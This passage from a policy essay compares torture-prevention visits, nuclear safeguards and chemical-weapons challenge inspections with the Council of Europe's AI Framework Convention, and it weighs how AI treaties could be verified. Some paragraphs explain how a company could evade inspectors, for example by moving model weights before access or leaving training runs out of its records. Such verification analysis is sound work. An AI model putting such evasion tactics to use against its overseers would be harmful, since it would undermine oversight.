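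X's change of auditor suggests that when a company replaces an auditor that has criticised it, the new auditor should have to follow up each earlier finding and report whether the fault remains. The company could still change auditors for good reasons, such as cost or expertise, but it could not avoid scrutiny of earlier findings by doing so. Assigning auditors by lot would be a stronger remedy where there are enough auditors.

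New York's ratio is worth copying as a first check because many organisations could afford to publish it every year. The state would need to name the tools the requirement covers, or at least make organisations publish their reasons for claiming an exemption. It would also have to adapt the formula for cases where being selected is bad for the person. Suppose the benefits tool flags 10% of seasonal workers and 5% of other claimants. The original formula would give the other claimants a ratio of 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5, making them look like the disadvantaged group. Counting the people who are not flagged would give seasonal workers a ratio of 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, which looks harmless even though the tool flags them twice as often.

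The state could instead divide the seasonal workers' flag rate by the other claimants' rate, which gives 2, and order a deeper audit whenever the result exceeds a limit such as 1.25. The agency would then have to give an auditor access to the claims, the outcomes and, if necessary, the model to find out why the rates differ. A high ratio would not prove discrimination, because fraud may be more common in some groups.

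## Inspection under other treaties

The Digital Services Act can give auditors access to a platform because the EU can fine a company that refuses. A treaty binds states, so it has to work through governments, but some treaties oblige governments to admit inspectors from an international body. The Council of Europe's Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) visits places of detention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can inspect sites where one state suspects another of breaking the ban on chemical weapons. The Framework Convention on AI has no inspectors, although the Council of Europe had about 35 years' experience with the CPT when it adopted the convention.

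### Visits to places of detention

Article 2 of the Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (1987) obliges each Party to permit visits to any place in its jurisdiction where a public authority deprives people of their liberty, including prisons, police stations, psychiatric hospitals and immigration centres. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT), which carries out the visits, has one seat for each Party, and no two members may have the same nationality. The Committee of Ministers elects members from lists that national parliamentarians put forward, but they serve as individuals and must be independent.

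The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) makes periodic visits and any others it thinks circumstances require. It doesn't have to wait for a complaint or for a request from another state. Once it has notified the government that it intends to visit, it may enter any place of detention at any time. Its members can go anywhere inside, interview detainees in private and contact anyone who may have useful information. The government must also tell them where it holds people.

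A government can object to the time or place of a visit by the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) only in exceptional circumstances, on grounds such as national defence or serious disorder in a prison. An objection delays the visit but does not cancel it. The government and the CPT must immediately look for another arrangement, and meanwhile the government must supply information about any person the CPT wanted to see. In exceptional cases, the government may also exclude an outside expert who is assisting the CPT.

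The CPT's report is confidential unless the government asks for its publication, which most governments do. By 12 October 2026 the CPT had made 568 visits, 251 of them outside the periodic programme, and had published 516 reports. Twenty countries have agreed to automatic publication of all future reports, according to the CPT's *35th General Report* (2026) and its foreword on recent additions.

If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve the situation, the CPT can issue a public statement by a two-thirds vote, after hearing the government's views. The CPT treats this as a last resort. The CPT's *Public statements* lists 11 statements on six countries between 1992 and 2024, including four on Russia.

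The CPT issued its July 2024 statement on Azerbaijan after what it called an "outright refusal" to cooperate. The authorities had not answered letters from its president or even the notification of a visit, according to the Civic Solidarity Platform's *Anti-torture Committee (CPT) issues public statement on Azerbaijan*. The CPT also published its report on a 2022 visit, which Azerbaijan could otherwise have kept secret. Fourteen months after the statement, the CPT returned for a periodic visit, and high-level talks followed in April 2026. The statement may have helped, though Azerbaijan could have had other reasons to resume cooperation.

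The CPT visited Russia 30 times between 1998 and 2021, but Russia kept 23 of the 27 resulting reports confidential. In October 2025, Russia gave notice that it was leaving the convention. Its withdrawal took effect on 1 November 2026, and no outside body now has a right to monitor its prisons.

The CPT's recommendations are not binding, and governments have left some unimplemented for years, as The Brussels Times' *New Council of Europe report calls for improving prison conditions* notes. The CPT complains that some states answer evidence of ill-treatment by repeating the law that forbids it. An AI company might similarly cite its safety policy when an auditor asks about a failure. Unlimited access helps because inspectors who have seen the cells can explain why the law didn't prevent ill-treatment.

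### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA has the narrower task of determining whether a state has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's checks, called safeguards. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the 1972 model for safeguards agreements.

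The state declares its nuclear material, keeps accounts of it and reports any changes. IAEA inspectors make their own measurements, and use equipment such as seals and cameras to detect unrecorded movements between visits. For each area of a plant, the IAEA then calculates how much material is unaccounted for:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 200, ships 180 and has 517 left. The shortfall is 500 + 200 − 180 − 517 = 3 kilograms. This may be a measurement error if the measurements are accurate only to within 4 kilograms, but the operator needs to explain it if they are accurate to within half a kilogram. The IAEA must therefore give the limits of accuracy with its figure.

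How often inspectors can visit may depend on how dangerous the material is. An older set of rules from 1965 measures uranium enriched to at least 1% in "effective kilograms", which equal its weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. A tonne of uranium enriched to 5% counts as 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 effective kilograms, while 100 kilograms enriched to 90% counts as 81. At a reactor, inspectors could make one routine inspection a year for the first amount and would have access at all times for the second.

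A state may object to an individual inspector, in which case the IAEA must propose someone else. If repeated refusals hamper inspections, the matter goes to the Board of Governors, where representatives of the member states make the IAEA's main decisions. A government can therefore reject an inspector it distrusts, but cannot easily use objections to avoid inspection. The IAEA must also protect commercial secrets and request only the information it needs. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, inspectors can examine the drawings on the state's premises, provided they remain available for further examination.

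These agreements worked best for material that states had declared. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol to help it find undeclared activities. According to the IAEA, a state that accepts the protocol must describe all aspects of its nuclear fuel cycle and give inspectors broader access. Inspectors can visit certain parts of declared sites at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances, and other locations at 24 hours' notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. They can also take environmental samples, which may contain traces of material that is no longer there.

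Article 7 of the model protocol provides for managed access, under which the host may shield sensitive items but must still let inspectors answer their question. For example, a company could cover a control panel that displays its production settings if inspectors could still confirm that the room contained no undeclared uranium. The United States submitted its own protocol along with a separate arrangement, which set out some of the measures it would use to protect sensitive information (*U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, 2002).

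The protocol is voluntary, and each participating state concludes its own with the IAEA. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015) says that enforcement is up to states. If the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, its Board can report this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions.

States can also remove nuclear material from safeguards for a military purpose that their agreements don't forbid, such as fuelling a submarine. They don't have to reveal classified details, but they must keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The Framework Convention's national security exception has no similar requirement, so a government can use an AI system under that exception without telling the other Parties that the system exists.

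### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any Party request a "challenge inspection" of any place under another Party's jurisdiction or control, including a private company's plant. The requesting state must identify the site and explain what it suspects and why. The inspectors are staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons who may not take instructions from any government, and none may come from the requesting or the inspected state.

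The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop an inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. It must decide within 12 hours, by a three-quarter majority of all its members, or 31 votes. The two states involved may not vote. Because the inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote to stop it, abstentions by a suspected state's allies do not help that state.

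The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the rest of the timetable. Hour 0 is when the inspectors arrive at the point of entry, usually an airport.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 1 hour of the request | The OPCW's Director-General confirms receipt |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the inspected state which site the team will visit |
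| Hour 0 | The team arrives and presents its mandate |
| By hour 12 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| By hour 24 | The state accepts the requested boundary of the site or proposes another |
| By hour 36 | The state brings the team to the boundary, where the team begins watching the exits |
| By hour 108 | The state gives access inside the boundary, even if the two sides still disagree about where it should run |
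| Up to 84 hours of inspection | The team inspects, and can stay longer if the state agrees |
| Within 72 hours of returning | The team submits a preliminary report |
| Within 20 days of the inspection | The inspected state receives a draft of the final report |

The time limits are shorter for a plant that the state has already declared to the OPCW. The team must reach it by hour 24, and the briefing before access may take no more than three hours.

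Suppose the site belongs to a company that makes pesticides with a secret catalyst. The state may have the company remove papers from desks, cover equipment and log off its computers. The state may also limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals relevant to the convention, so the inspectors would not learn the recipe, and may let the inspectors choose only some of the buildings. If they pick five of 20 buildings at random, they have a 25% chance of finding a weapons laboratory hidden in one building. The chance rises to about 60% if the laboratory takes up three buildings.

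The state must make every reasonable effort to show that everything it shields is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It can't use these protections to hide a violation. The inspectors should begin with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable and go further only as they consider necessary. They don't have to exhaust every other means first, unlike a notified body that wants to examine a model under the AI Act.

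The inspected state may ask the OPCW to remove confidential information from the draft report. The OPCW should agree where possible, but it makes the final decision. All Parties to the convention receive the final report, which must include an assessment of how well the state cooperated. If OpenAI had been subject to this redaction rule, it could have asked METR to remove excerpts of its agents' reasoning, but METR would have made the final decision.

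The procedure is impressive as written, but the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention entered into force in 1997. Governments have accused one another of violations in that time, but a request could reveal intelligence sources, provoke a request in return, or embarrass the accuser if the inspectors find nothing. The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that.

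The OPCW cannot make up for states' reluctance, because its staff "cannot initiate any investigation", according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). States have instead arranged special missions to Syria, Ukraine and other countries. Even an urgent request could face practical problems. By May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 Parties had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not provided information about radio frequencies they could use.

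Syria also shows the weakness of relying on declarations. In June 2026 its new authorities declared facilities, munitions and storage sites that the Assad government had left out, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. OPCW staff had concluded years earlier that the original declaration was incomplete, and the Parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Assad evidently still did not correct it. The Parties restored the rights in July 2026, after the new authorities opened more sites, and the OPCW's council approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stockpile, AP reported.

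### How the Framework Convention differs

| | Torture prevention | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the inspector | An independent committee, with Council of Europe staff | The IAEA | The OPCW | National law decides |
| What triggers access | The committee's own decision | An agreed inspection plan or the IAEA's own questions | Another state's request | National law decides |
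| What a state may withhold | Very little, though it can delay a visit | Sensitive details, if the IAEA can still reach a conclusion | Sensitive details, if the state tries to answer the suspicion another way | Whatever a "proper balance" of interests allows |
| Who sees the report | The state, and the public if the state agrees | The IAEA's Board and staff who need it | All Parties, without confidential details | The treaty requires no auditor's report |
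| What follows refusal | A public statement | A report to the Board and possibly the Security Council | Measures by the Parties and possibly referral to the United Nations | Talks between the Parties and non-binding recommendations |

None of the three inspection systems lets the inspected site choose or pay its inspector. States fund the OPCW according to the United Nations' scale of contributions, so a chemical company is never its client. This removes the conflict of interest that worried the researchers in Gujarat, although governments can still put pressure on inspectors through the budget. The CPT made a record 22 visits in 2025, and extra money from governments made four of them possible.

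The right to start an inspection matters at least as much as the right to see everything once it has begun. OPCW inspectors have strong powers in a challenge inspection but have never used them, because no government has requested one. The CPT has made 251 visits on its own initiative outside its periodic programme. An AI treaty that relied on complaints by other governments would probably lead to few inspections, because governments have even less reason to challenge a foreign benefits agency's software than a suspected weapons plant.

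### Proposals for verified AI agreements

Researchers have begun to propose AI treaties with their own inspectors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. The paper proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computing power used in training, ban some research, track AI chips and check what their owners use them for.

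Inspectors would probably start with computing centres. The number of chips needed for a training run depends on the total computation C, the useful speed of each chip s and the time available t:

number of chips = C / (s × t)

The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 40% of that is useful, finishing a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, would take about 10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 × 10⁶), or roughly 10,000 chips. With their cooling, they would draw about 15 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from an electricity company. But the largest computing centres have many times that number of chips, so a forbidden run could take place in part of a known site. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

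Inspectors could learn some of this from training records. Developers save copies of a model during training. An inspector could choose a stretch of training at random, rerun it from one saved copy and check whether the result matches the next. If a company had falsified 5% of the stretches, checking 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of exposing this, by the same formula that applies to random tests of a model. The rerun may not match exactly, because chips can round numbers differently, so the parties would need to agree on how large a difference to allow. This check would miss any training run that the company had left out of its records.

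| What inspectors examine | Question | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing centres | How many chips are there, and where? | Site visits, serial numbers, satellite images, power records | A complete international register of chips |
| Training records | What did the chips do? | Logs, saved copies, repeated stretches of training | Tamper-resistant monitoring of large groups of chips |
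| Models | What can the finished system do? | Tests on the developer's premises, and enclaves for smaller models | Confidential testing of the largest models |

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as through whistleblower programmes. To cheat undetected, an inspected state would have to defeat several of these at once. The paper acknowledges that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against a state determined to cheat, so a treaty signed today would have to rely mainly on visits, records and people willing to talk.

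### Does arms control suit software?

Arms control offers a fairly strong precedent for protecting secrets during AI inspections. Chemical companies and nuclear plants also have valuable secrets, and states still found ways to let inspectors in. An AI company could show an inspector how many chips it has without revealing its model weights, and could use a secure enclave to answer a question about a model. Managed access also rightly requires whoever conceals something from inspectors to offer another way to answer their question.

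The comparison with nuclear safeguards is much less convincing for copying. The IAEA's material balance equation works because a kilogram of plutonium that leaves a plant is missing from the stock. The same equation works for chips but not for models, because copying a model leaves the original in place. A model of 2,000 gigabytes fits on a few hard drives, and running it takes only a few dozen chips. Inspectors might therefore detect an illegal training run, but they would have little hope of proving that no illegal copy exists.

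An OPCW team may have to wait 108 hours for access to a site, while the state records vehicles leaving it. A company could send a 2,000-gigabyte AI model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes, then delete its own copy before inspectors gained access. Chemical weapons can leave traces that inspectors detect later, but a deleted file may leave none. AI inspectors would need continuous records that the company cannot alter, and someone would have to monitor the site's network connections as well as its gates.

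Limits on computing power have a related problem because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If they cut it by two-thirds every year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and would end up inspecting universities and ordinary businesses. The IAEA has an easier task because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same.

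The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private sites, which weakens the objection that AI is mostly private. Each government has to make sure that its companies comply. The convention also allows for constitutional limits on searches and seizures, which would matter in the United States. But a government may be less willing to let inspectors into a company worth over a trillion dollars than into a pesticide factory, especially if it thinks they will help foreign competitors or if its armed forces use the company's models.

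These difficulties affect treaties meant to limit the most powerful AI far more than treaties meant to protect people from unfair decisions. An inspector checking the benefits agency's fraud-scoring tool needs to see the past decisions, the people who act on them and the copy that scores the claims, all of which are in known offices. The inspector does not need to count every copy of the tool. For that purpose, the torture committee is a better model than either weapons treaty.

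### How the Framework Convention could gain inspectors

The preamble of the Framework Convention allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, and under Article 23 the Parties consult on possible additions and amendments. An amendment needs the approval of the Committee of Ministers, and any Party could block it. A protocol, which is a separate treaty attached to the convention, could bind only the states that ratify it. The IAEA's Additional Protocol works similarly, since states that refuse it keep their older agreements.

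The drafters would have to write the protocol as an optional addition. The torture convention's two protocols instead changed the convention itself, so all its Parties had to accept them. The protocols opened for signature in 1993 and did not enter into force until March 2002.

A protocol could create a small committee of independent members with its own staff, modelled on the torture committee. After notifying a government, it could visit any public body that uses AI to make or inform decisions about people. At the benefits agency, it could read the contract and the test results, run past claims through the fraud-scoring tool and question caseworkers in private. The agency might not hold the model, so the protocol should also require governments to buy such tools only from vendors that agree to admit the committee. The committee would send its report to the government in confidence, and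 could issue a public statement if the government refused access or ignored serious faults. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has promised to react to the torture committee's statements, and could do the same for the new committee's.

If the committee's findings were confidential, people whom the tool had wrongly accused might not learn of them for years, or ever. The protocol could reduce this problem by requiring automatic publication after six months, except for trade secrets and personal data. Twenty countries have already accepted automatic publication of reports on their prisons, even though those are usually more embarrassing than reports on software.

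A protocol limiting the training of frontier models would fit the Framework Convention badly. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the treaty covers only systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and is not meant to regulate AI technology as such. It also excludes national defence. States that wanted such limits would do better to negotiate a separate treaty, which would be of little use without China. China took no part in negotiating the Framework Convention and has not signed it.

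The history of the torture convention suggests that a right of entry would not deter the few states willing to ratify, although governments may argue that it would. The convention opened for signature in November 1987 with unlimited access to places of detention and no reservations allowed, and 18 states had ratified it by 1991. However, those governments were giving access to their own buildings. Many of the companies that supply public bodies with AI are American, so a European committee could examine how an agency uses a model but might still need the vendor's consent to examine the model itself.
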